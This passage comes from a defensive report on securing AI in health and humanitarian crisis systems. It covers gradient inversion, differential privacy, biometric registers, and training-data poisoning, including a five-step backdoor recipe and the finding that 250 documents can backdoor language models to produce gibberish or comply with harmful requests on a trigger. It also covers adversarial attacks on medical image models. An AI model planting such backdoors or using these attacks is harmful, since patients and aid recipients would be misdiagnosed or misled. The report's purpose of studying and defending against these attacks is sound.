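
In the simplest case, a model multiplies each number in a record *x* by a weight, adds a constant and trains on that record alone. The gradient for the weights is *e* × *x*, where *e* is the model's error signal, and the gradient for the constant is *e*. Dividing the first by the second recovers the entire record. With 100 records in a batch, the update averages their gradients, so simple division no longer works. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* describes how an attacker can instead start with an invented record, calculate the update it would have produced, and keep adjusting the record until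 its update matches the real one. This is called gradient inversion, and the most likely attacker is whoever runs the server.

Researchers disagree about whether gradient inversion works in practice. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) concluded that recovering images from modern, well-optimised models "appears improbable", even from an update based on one image. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, but they strengthened the existing attack before testing it. They assumed that the server follows the rules and studied only the guess-and-adjust method. They excluded attacks that solve for the records directly, arguing that these typically require the server to tamper with the model or the training.

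Newer results weaken that reasoning. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 with a direct attack that only observed an honestly trained network. Their clients shared an update after every training step, so letting each hospital take many steps before it shares anything should make the attack harder. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that sharing smaller updates is not enough by itself, because a server that chooses the model's design can add parts that leak more.

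Tables may be a bigger worry than images, since case lists and aid registers are tables. The attack in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovers rows exactly and checks mathematically that each one is correct. Tables had seemed safer because a wrong row of numbers looks much like a right one, whereas an attacker can see whether a reconstructed X-ray looks like a chest.

Uncertainty about these attacks can also hold projects back. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health care providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the shared model weights might expose patient data, and the project was not extended.

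### Protections, from collection to training

The best first step is to collect less data, because attackers can't steal data that an agency never collected. Ebola responders need a contact's name, phone number and location, but a model that forecasts demand for beds needs only daily counts by district. An age band can often replace a date of birth, which was one of the five details that unlocked patients' notes in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment.

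**Deleting personal data early** limits how much a thief can steal. Responders monitor contacts of Ebola patients for 21 days, so software could automatically erase the details of those who stay well soon afterwards. Family-tracing records can't be deleted this early because relatives may search for decades. Deletion also has to cover backups and copies used for training. A model trained on the deleted records may still reveal them until its developers retrain it without them.

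An agency can also **separate identities from case data** by keeping names in one system and medical or protection details in another, linked by a random code. It then gives model developers only the case data. The separation is much less useful if one administrator account can open both systems. Replacing names with codes also doesn't make people anonymous. A record of a 34-year-old midwife with six children, from a village of 200 people, identifies her even without her name.

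**Encryption** protects the data on a lost tablet or in an intercepted message. As the ICRC breach showed, it does little against an intruder posing as an administrator, so agencies also need to **limit access**. Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, and a cap on how many files an account can open slows down an intruder who still gets in. At 40 files a day, a caseworker would need 35 years to read 515,000 records. A cap of 200 a day would rarely inconvenience staff, but administrators could switch it off, so lifting it should require a second person's approval.

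Caps on queries work less well for models. Knolle and colleagues' attack needs only one query per record, so a cap would stop someone from testing a whole town but would still let them test one person. The operator of a sensitive model therefore has to control who can use it.

An agency that uses federated learning for **training without pooling records** should combine it with secure aggregation, which encrypts each hospital's update so that the server sees only the total. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* adopts this as a defence against membership inference. Secure aggregation matters most when the partners can't fully vouch for the server's operator. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* argues that international projects should plan for a malicious server, because their governance may be inconsistent and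 they cannot rule out insider threats. The drawback is that secure aggregation makes a harmful update from one hospital harder to spot. Neither federated learning nor secure aggregation protects the finished model from attackers who query it.

### Adding noise

The last protection is to add random noise to what an agency publishes or to how it trains a model. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. A randomised procedure *M* meets the limit ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*,

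Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, exp(ε) is about 1.65, so including one person in the data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour is on a list of patients, seeing a count protected this way could raise that to at most 62%.

Suppose a health agency wants to publish the number of cases in a district with ε = 0.5. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8, and falls between −6 and 6 95% of the time.

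With noise added, a true count of 400 will usually be published as a figure between 394 and 406, and nobody would act differently. But a true count of 3 could easily come out as anything from −3 to 9. About one time in nine, it will be zero or less, and the district will seem to have no cases. An alert service exists to find as few as three cases of Ebola, so the agency should give responders the exact count and add noise only to the public figures.

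Repeated publication weakens the protection. If the agency publishes the number of patients in hospital every day for a week, with fresh noise each time, someone who stays all week appears in seven counts and the total ε is 3.5. Keeping the total at 0.5 would take seven times as much noise each day, with a standard deviation of about 20. A count that can include the same person more than once also requires more noise. If one patient can contribute three positive tests to a count of tests, the noise scale has to rise from 2 to 6.

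Developers can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how far each record can change an update and then adding noise to the update. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) call this the strongest possible protection for training. In Knolle and colleagues' tests, a smaller ε, which means a stricter privacy guarantee, made it harder to infer whether a record was in the training data. At the strictest setting, a few patients were still more exposed than the guarantee seemed to allow, because it covered single records and some patients had several. Developers can fix this by limiting how far all of a patient's records together can change an update.

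Noise also reduces accuracy, more for some patients than for others. Models already learn less about patient groups with few records, and *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) warns that differential privacy amplifies this. Those groups are often the most exposed to membership inference, so the patients who most need protection may get the worst diagnoses from a model trained this way. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic and cite recent models that combined strong privacy guarantees with little loss of accuracy. A crisis team with a few hundred records will find that harder, because the same amount of noise obscures more of the information in a small dataset. It makes sense to try a simpler model and shorter training first, measure the risk for each patient rather than on average, and add noise if being in the data could put someone in danger.

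### Biometric registration of refugees

Adding noise is of little use for a register of fingerprints or iris scans, because the register has to recognise individuals. The argument for such registers is that many refugees arrive without papers, and a scan gives them an identity that they can't lose and that a clerk can check in seconds. Scans prevent people from collecting another family's ration with a stolen card. They also make it hard to register twice under different names, which matters to donors and, when food is short, to other people who need it.

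These checks don't all need the same data. A scanner can confirm that a card belongs to the person holding it by comparing their fingerprint with the data on the card, which can be the only copy. To catch double registration, the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already registered, which requires a central database.

A large database also produces more false matches. Suppose a scanner matches two different people once in a million comparisons. In a register of 500,000, a newcomer would have about a 39% chance of matching at least one stranger. Agencies can reduce such errors by scanning several fingers and both eyes, but anyone who steals the database then gets more data about each person.

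The main argument against central registers is that nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. An agency can store biometrics in a scrambled form and change the scrambling after a theft, but that doesn't help if the thief has the original images.

Governments may also pass the data on. Bangladesh registered Rohingya refugees jointly with the UN refugee agency, then gave details from the registration to Myanmar, the country they had fled. Scanners also fail on some people, such as labourers with worn fingertips, who may go without food unless every distribution point has another way to confirm their identity.

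The Soufan Center expects such concerns to grow as aid agencies collect more biometrics and use more AI, sometimes at donors' urging. Storing the data on cards seems the better default. An agency should measure how much aid it loses to double registration before building a central register. If the losses are large, it can still build one later, but it can't get the data back once someone has copied the register.

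## Keeping false data out of training sets and live reports

An intruder who can copy a register of refugees can often edit it too, and some attackers can feed false data to a crisis system without breaking into anything. In the outbreak-alert service described earlier, someone could tamper with the old articles used to train the model to recognize outbreaks, new clinic reports, or the reference list of clinic locations.

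A false clinic report distorts one day's figures, and the operator can delete it. A false entry in a reference list misleads every user until someone corrects it, which may take years if nobody has a reason to look. False training examples change the model itself, so deleting them doesn't fix the model until developers retrain it. A false live report can also become a training example if nobody removes it and the service saves its reports to train the next version of the model.

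### Flipped labels and backdoors

The simplest way to poison training data is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels. Suppose the alert service learns from 10,000 old articles that analysts marked as relevant or irrelevant. Twenty of them mention dead cattle, and analysts marked 16 of these as relevant. A simple model would give the next article about dead cattle a 16/20, or 80%, chance of being relevant and pass it on. Someone who wants to hide an anthrax outbreak, such as the cattle trader, could use a stolen password to flip 10 of those 16 labels. After training on the changed labels, the model would give the article a 6/20, or 30%, chance of being relevant and discard it.

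The attacker has changed only one label in a thousand, so the model's overall accuracy barely changes. A random recheck of 500 articles would probably miss the change, because it would include only 0.5 flipped labels on average. Rechecking a few articles on every topic works much better, because even five of the cattle articles would almost certainly include a wrong label.

A backdoor leaves the model accurate until the attacker wants it to fail:

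1. The attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in the corner of a scan.
2. They plant training examples that pair the trigger with the output they want, such as "irrelevant".
3. Developers train the model as usual. It learns the real task from the clean examples and the link between trigger and output from the planted ones.
4. Developers test the model on clean data, where the trigger never appears, and it passes.
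5. The attacker later puts the trigger into a real input and gets the chosen output.

A backdoor suits attackers who supply the input themselves, such as an army that can paint a trigger on its own trucks. It would be of little use to the cattle trader, who can't control how other people write about dead cattle.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

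The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

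The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further for a particular job. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This is probably the more important result for crisis systems, because a health agency is much more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to build one. The agency may also collect its training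 examples from dozens of clinics that it can't supervise closely.

Planting 250 documents on the web isn't difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. But they did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that companies give models before release. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and teaching a model to give subtly wrong advice might take more documents.

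*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes an attack that teaches a model false medical information and needs no trigger. The researchers replaced part of The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, according to a summary by NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work. In the vaccine test, that share came to 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

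Two thousand articles is eight times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. This fits the guess that false facts take more text than gibberish because true articles on the same subject counteract them, but the experiments differ too much for a close comparison. The study's supplement shows that names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, and that most of the medical terms come from PubMed, an index of biomedical research that is harder to tamper with than an ordinary website. A lie about a little-known drug therefore has few true statements to counteract it, as would almost any lie about a new disease in its first weeks.

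The researchers also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It would work less well early in a pandemic, because the graph would contain nothing about the new disease.

A hospital can be affected by poisoned text even if it never collects any from the web. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained and shared. What a shared model learned from poisoned text can carry over into the models built on it.

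### False reports in live feeds

People fooled automated systems with false live data long before language models existed. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos to look for North Vietnamese supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground".

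In a pandemic, much of the false data comes from ordinary people protecting themselves. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a Kenyan study in which only 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that almost 90% did not. A forecasting model that used these answers uncorrected would assume that more than eight times as many people wore masks as actually did. Vaccination records are more accurate, but 5–15% are still wrong, partly because of delays and clerical errors.

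Su and colleagues model reporting during an epidemic as a game between the public and a health authority. People decide what to report by weighing the benefit of a false claim, such as being allowed to work, against the harm a worse epidemic would do to everyone. The authority decides how much to believe them and adjusts its advice. Sometimes the game settles into a state where people give the same answer whatever they actually do, so the authority learns nothing from their answers. Even then, in the team's simulations, a well-designed policy could keep the epidemic under control.

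The authority can do this because it also sees hospital admissions. It assumes that admissions *H* are a fixed share ξ of infections *I*:

*H* = ξ × *I*

If the survey answers imply 1,000 infections, and 2% of infected people need a hospital bed, the authority should see 20 admissions. If it sees 60, it has reason to trust the answers less. But a new variant that made people three times as likely to need a bed would produce the same mismatch even if everyone answered truthfully. The model also describes many people who each distort their answers a little, not one attacker with a thousand fake accounts. And the hospital figures are the authority's only check on the answers, so an attacker who can alter those figures can hide the mismatch.

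There seems to be no published attack on a conflict forecast such as VIEWS. The closest experiment is in weather forecasting. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes small, calculated changes to less than 0.1% of the measurements that an AI forecasting model receives. In one test the changes hid Cyclone Amphan, which hit Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020, from the forecast. In another they moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall. An aid agency that relied on such a forecast to send supplies ahead of a storm could send them to the wrong coast.

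An attack that precise requires detailed knowledge of the forecasting model, but cruder attacks don't. FluSight combines many teams' forecasts, so tampering with one team's model would change the result only slightly. But every team needs figures on past hospital admissions. If an attacker changed those figures, the forecasts could all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would make them seem reliable.

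### The school in Minab

A neglected reference database can do as much harm as a sabotaged one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead. It notes that by June the US had not admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, so much of the public account of the cause comes from unnamed officials.

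The data error is the best-supported part of that account. The school building once stood inside the base. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which summarised US reporting, commercial images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. The school also had its own website.

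An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but never updated the database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Sgourdou (2026), relaying a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, writes that military personnel ignored warnings about old data in the database.

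Sources disagree more about AI's role. According to Gizmodo, officials told the *New York Times* in March that AI was an unlikely cause. Former military officials and others said much the same to Albergotti (2026), who argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI might have caught the mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. According to Ifeng, some of them had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

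These accounts are compatible, because people made the error years earlier and the software may then have passed it on as a recommendation. It seems other operators can learn the most from the gap between what some staff expected of Maven and what Palantir says it was responsible for, because it's easy to assume that a system with so much data also checks it.

None of these reports suggests that anyone tampered with the database. But if the reviews missed a painted playground for years, they would have been very unlikely to catch a false entry designed to look right.

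More checking would not have taken long. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. At half an hour each, comparing them with recent images would have taken about 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was military before approving a strike. It isn't clear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting of the intelligence on Minab, and Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site.

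### Corrupting data as a strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that once armed forces rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy, and that this could also have profound consequences for civilians who use data. They point to Maven's role in the Iran war and to Russia, China and Israel adopting their own decision support systems.

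Civilians are at risk because armies use so much civilian data. Sherman (2026) describes reports to US Central Command that an adversary, probably Iran, had tracked American troops using commercial location data, which typically comes from phone apps and advertising. An army whose soldiers are being tracked this way has a good reason to fill the market with false locations. Epidemiologists use the same kind of data to estimate how people carry a disease from town to town, so the false locations would make their forecasts worse, even if nobody meant to attack them. Similarly, false satellite navigation signals aimed at drones already give airliners wrong positions.

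Shared storage creates the same problem. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, describes a hypothetical case in which Ukrainian officials consider deleting data on a Russian company's server. Weapons use some of the data, but the operation would probably delete civilian data as well. Those civilians would lose their data whether or not the operation was lawful.

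After Minab, some targeting experts proposed that software automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. That might well have saved the school. But if armies were known to do this, a commander could protect a barracks by listing it as a school. After a few such cases, the other side would stop believing the listings, and real schools would be less safe than before. The check is still worth having, provided that a listing prompts a closer look rather than settling the matter.

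Armies may not corrupt data on a large scale, because false data in a shared source also misleads the side that planted it and its effects are hard to predict. Jamming a radio link gives quicker and more certain results. Bresnick and Probasco's argument seems strongest for live feeds and reference databases, where a false entry can take effect the same day. Poisoning an enemy's training data requires guessing what the enemy will collect, then waiting months for a new model.

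### Nine clinics and one false number

Operators can't keep out every false report, so they also need calculations that one false report can't wreck. Suppose nine clinics report these case counts:

10, 12, 11, 9, 13, 10, 11, 12, 11

The total is 99, so the mean is 11. The median, the middle value when the counts are in order, is also 11. If an attacker changes one of the 11s to 500, the total becomes 588 and the mean rises to about 65, which would suggest a region-wide epidemic. The median stays at 11. Even if the attacker changed four of the nine counts to 500, the median could not rise above 13, the highest unaltered count. To raise it further, they would have to control five clinics.

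However, the median would also hide a real outbreak, because arithmetic alone can't distinguish a true count of 500 from a false one. If one clinic really had 500 cases, the median would still be 11, and an alert service that relied only on the median would miss the outbreak.

A compromise is to limit how much any one source can affect the result. If the service caps each clinic at twice its usual number, the 500 becomes 22 and the mean rises only to 12.2. The cap should be based on a long record. If it were twice the previous week's count, an attacker could double the false number every week and get from 11 to 500 in six weeks.

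The service should therefore use a capped mean or a median to calculate the regional trend. It should also have someone phone any clinic whose count jumps. A call takes a few minutes and settles most cases. The caller should use a number already on file, because whoever sent a false report may have included a false phone number.

None of these methods helps against an attacker who hides cases. If a clinic has 60 cases and someone changes the figure to 11, the report will look normal whether the system uses the mean, the median or the cap. Only another source can reveal the change, such as the laboratory that tested the samples or a pharmacy that has run out of a drug.

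Extra data sources protect against tampering only if they are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source. If a clinic and a laboratory send their figures over separate systems, the chance of corrupting both is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the laboratory's figures pass through the clinic's computer, the chance is still 10%, because an attacker who compromises that computer can change both sets of figures.

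In federated learning, the server can take the median of the hospitals' updates so that one malicious hospital can't change the model much. The drawback is that a hospital with unusual patients looks much like an attacker. Taking the median also conflicts with basic secure aggregation, which gives the server only the total of the updates. Partners therefore have to decide whether they worry more about a dishonest server or a dishonest hospital.

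### Provenance, signatures and clean copies

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what was done to it. For a clinic's report, it should include who entered each figure, when and on which device, and every later change. These records are most useful after something goes wrong. If the operator learns that a news site has been taking money to publish false stories, staff can use the provenance records to find and remove the training examples and alerts that came from that site, and keep the rest.

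A digital signature reveals whether a report was changed in transit. The clinic's device combines the report with a secret key to produce a short code, which the receiver checks with a matching public key. If someone has changed 11 to 500, the check fails. A signature can't show that the original figure was true, because the check also passes if a nurse types 500 by mistake or a thief enters it on an unlocked tablet. Requiring signatures would also exclude many useful sources, such as villagers who phone in rumours and have no key, so an unsigned report should still be treated as a reason to investigate.

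The Minab record was out of date but authentic, so it too would have passed a signature check. A reference database therefore also needs to record when someone last verified each entry, and software needs to reject any entry that hasn't been verified within a set period. That period should be shorter when an error could do more harm. A year might be fine for a clinic's address, but a target needs a fresh check before every strike.

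Finally, operators need clean copies to return to. An ordinary backup is enough after ransomware, because the damage is obvious, but poisoning can go unnoticed for months. Intruders had been in the Red Cross servers for 70 days. If they had been altering records all that time and the organisation had kept only 30 days of backups, every copy would have contained false data. Keeping one copy a month for a year or two costs little compared with losing every clean copy. At least one copy should be stored where no administrator account can change it, and operators should save the model along with its training data.

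Staff can find the last clean copy of the data by comparing successive copies and looking for changes that nobody can explain. They then restore that copy, add back the later data that they can verify, and retrain the model. Retraining is slow for a large language model but may take only minutes for a model that sorts news articles, which is a good reason to use a small model where it is adequate. Keeping old copies of personal data conflicts with the advice to delete it early, so an agency should keep long histories of case counts and reference lists but not of patients' names.

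## Protecting models that read medical images

Clean training data doesn't protect a model from evasion attacks, which can change a scan so slightly that a radiologist would notice nothing.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest image model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An X-ray shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for such models, has 50,176 of them. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the weights have an average size of 0.004, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so every change lowers the score:

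50,176 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 2

The model converts a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). A score of 1 means a 73% chance of pneumonia and a score of −1 means 27%, so a 1% change in brightness is enough to turn a probable case into a probable non-case.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it. If every weight is 0.004 in size, random changes typically move the score by √50,176 × 0.00004, or about 0.009, while the attack moves it 224 times as far. A model can therefore stay accurate on images from a noisy scanner and still be easy to fool on purpose.

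Real image models are not linear, but for very small changes they behave enough like linear models for the same trick to work. The best-known version is the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows how brightening each pixel would change the loss. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, so each pixel gets brighter or darker by ε. To push the model towards a particular wrong label, the attacker calculates the loss for that label and subtracts the change instead of adding it. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε.

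### One pattern for every X-ray

Calculating a new change for each patient is inconvenient for an attacker because it requires having every image in advance. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. They attacked two versions of COVID-Net, an open-source model that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They worked through the training images, adjusting the pattern whenever it failed to fool the model and keeping it within a size limit.

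When the attack's changes were limited to 2% of the size of an average image, the two models misread 85.7 to 87.4% of the test images. Random noise of the same size led them to misread at most 22.1%. The attack made the models label nearly every image COVID-19, and the error rate was high because 200 of the 231 test images (87%) showed something else.

Hirano and colleagues suspect that the training data made this label so easy to trigger. Only 152 of the 13,569 training images showed COVID-19, and the developers had given those images extra weight to compensate. Any team that builds a model in the first weeks of an outbreak is likely to face the same imbalance.

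A hospital would soon notice if every patient seemed to have COVID-19, but it would be slower to notice if none did. When the researchers added a 2% pattern designed to produce the label "normal", the models labelled 93.9 to 98.3% of test images normal, including almost all the COVID-19 cases. With a 1% pattern, the smaller model still labelled almost all of the COVID-19 images correctly.

The researchers then tried adversarial retraining on the smaller model. In each of five rounds, they made ten new patterns, added them to half of the training images and trained the model further with the correct labels. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 90%, and a new 2% pattern now fooled the model on only 22.1% of test images (the match with the figure for random noise is a coincidence). But the model still misread 45% of the pneumonia images, which an agency that looked only at the average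 would have missed.

### Newer models

The weakness remains after six years of progress. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked three classifiers that look for 15 chest conditions at once. The classifiers had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.83 on unaltered images. The fast gradient sign method reduced all three to about 0.52, close to guessing. The team's own attack, which uses an image generator to redraw the X-ray slightly, reduced them to between 0.44 and 0.49.

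The results varied more when the task was to detect only atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The fast gradient method cut one classifier's AUC from 0.79 to 0.50 but another's only from 0.76 to 0.73. An operator's own model may therefore be more or less vulnerable than a published result suggests.

These attacks were also sometimes visible. The fast gradient method left obvious noise across the X-rays. The redrawn images looked much more natural, and a clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of the single-condition images but only 73.8% of the others. In the remaining quarter of that second group, the redrawing may have changed the visible signs of disease, so the classifier may not have been wrong to change its answer.

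Hospitals are also starting to use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of about 89,000 medical images with questions to test two fine-tuned versions of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. One version answers directly and the other reasons first. Both scored about 95% on unaltered images, but projected gradient descent attacks cut their accuracy to 25–26%, no better than guessing among four options.

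The same model without fine-tuning scored 78% on unaltered images and 59.5% under attack, so fine-tuning made the model much more accurate on unaltered images but also much easier to fool. The paper doesn't explain why. The tuned model may have learned to rely on fine details that happen to go with the right answer in this collection. A health agency that adapts an open model to its own scans should test it under attack again afterwards.

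These were all white-box attacks. Two other teams used public models to create altered images, then tested them on commercial models they couldn't inspect. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, altered 100 chest X-rays without querying their target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which then misdiagnosed 61% of them. They give no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, so the attack may not have caused all of those errors. On everyday photographs, the attack raised the error rate of a related model, GPT-4o, from 2.2% to 32.0%.

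*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that alter only parts of the image with no diagnostic value. A language model scored how badly each attack corrupted the diagnosis, from 0 to 1. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, an open general-purpose model, but about 0.47 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason. Reasoning may help a model correct an initial misreading of the image. In Pramana and colleagues' tests, however, reasoning made no difference until they also trained the models on attacked images, and then it added only about two percentage points.

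Some medical AI assistants look up similar past cases before they answer, which gives attackers another way to manipulate them. In *Medusa* (2025), altered images caused such assistants to retrieve the wrong evidence and report pneumonia or fluid in healthy lungs.

### What access the attacker needs

To carry out any of these attacks in a hospital, an attacker has to change the image after the scanner takes it and before the model reads it. The attacker also needs the model itself, or a similar one to practise on. Adversarial patches are of little use here because the attacker can't easily put one inside a patient's chest.

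Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that an attacker who can change stored scans can add or remove signs of disease. They trained two image generators on a free collection of 888 CT scans, one to draw lung tumours and one to fill in healthy tissue. Each took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, redraws its contents and pastes it back. The same attacker also has simpler options, such as swapping two patients' files or editing the model's answer on its way to the medical record.

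Three radiologists read 70 altered scans mixed with 30 real ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had tumours added and missed it in 94% of those whose scans had tumours removed. Even after the radiologists were told about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A leading AI screening model got every altered scan wrong, although the changes were not designed to exploit it.

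With the hospital's permission, one member of the team waited at night for cleaning staff to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to attach a pocket-sized computer to the CT scanner's network cable. From the waiting room, the team could monitor the device, which could intercept and alter scans because the hospital sent them without effective encryption. Within ten minutes, it had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. A test at one hospital several years ago is limited evidence of how common such weaknesses are now, but the researchers also found 842 image archives exposed to the internet.

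Tampering of this kind requires no knowledge of the diagnostic model. *Jekyll* (2021) describes a similar attack and doesn't assume that the attacker can query the model. For most people who want a false diagnosis, altering the visible disease is therefore easier than a gradient attack, and it is more useful because it also deceives the doctor.

A gradient attack makes more sense when no doctor looks at the image, or when the attacker wants the doctor to see nothing wrong. An attacker could use one to move a patient to the bottom of an automated waiting list while leaving a scan that would look untouched to an investigator. People who submit their own images, for an insurance claim or a remote consultation, can alter them without breaking into any system. A universal pattern would also suit malware on a scanner, since the attacker can prepare it in advance and the malware only has to add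 it to each image.

Hirano and colleagues warn that someone could use such attacks in a pandemic to push the number of recorded cases up or down. That would only work where the count depends on AI readings of X-rays. Laboratory tests were the main way of confirming COVID-19, and altering an X-ray doesn't affect their results.

The experiments on COVID-19 models are good evidence that this kind of model is fragile but weak evidence that patients were put at risk, because many of the attacked models may never have been fit for clinical use. COVID-Net's developers meant it as a reference model for other researchers to build on. Its test set contained only 31 COVID-19 images, so even a model that recognised all of them could plausibly miss one case in eleven. Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, used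 far more data, 33,920 X-rays from ten collections, and still wrote that their models were not ready for live use. Abdulkareem and Petersen found in 2021 that few of the pandemic's AI tools had been deployed successfully.

When the next pandemic starts, hospitals may already be routinely using AI models to read medical images. *CalCErt* (2026) notes that regulators are approving more and more of these systems.

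### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most common defence. At every step of training, developers attack the current version of the model and then teach it the correct answer for the attacked image. In symbols, they look for the model settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with δ no larger than ε.

The inner part finds the most damaging small change δ for each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. The table shows how accuracy changed in two studies. Its last column gives the share of images someone would have to attack before the trained model made fewer mistakes overall.

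| Model | Unaltered images, before → after | Attacked images, before → after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' best chest X-ray classifier | 97.0% → 96.2% | 64.6% → 95.0% | 2.6% |
| Pramana and colleagues' vision-language model, answering directly | 95.4% → 92.8% | 26.1% → 82.3% | 4.5% |

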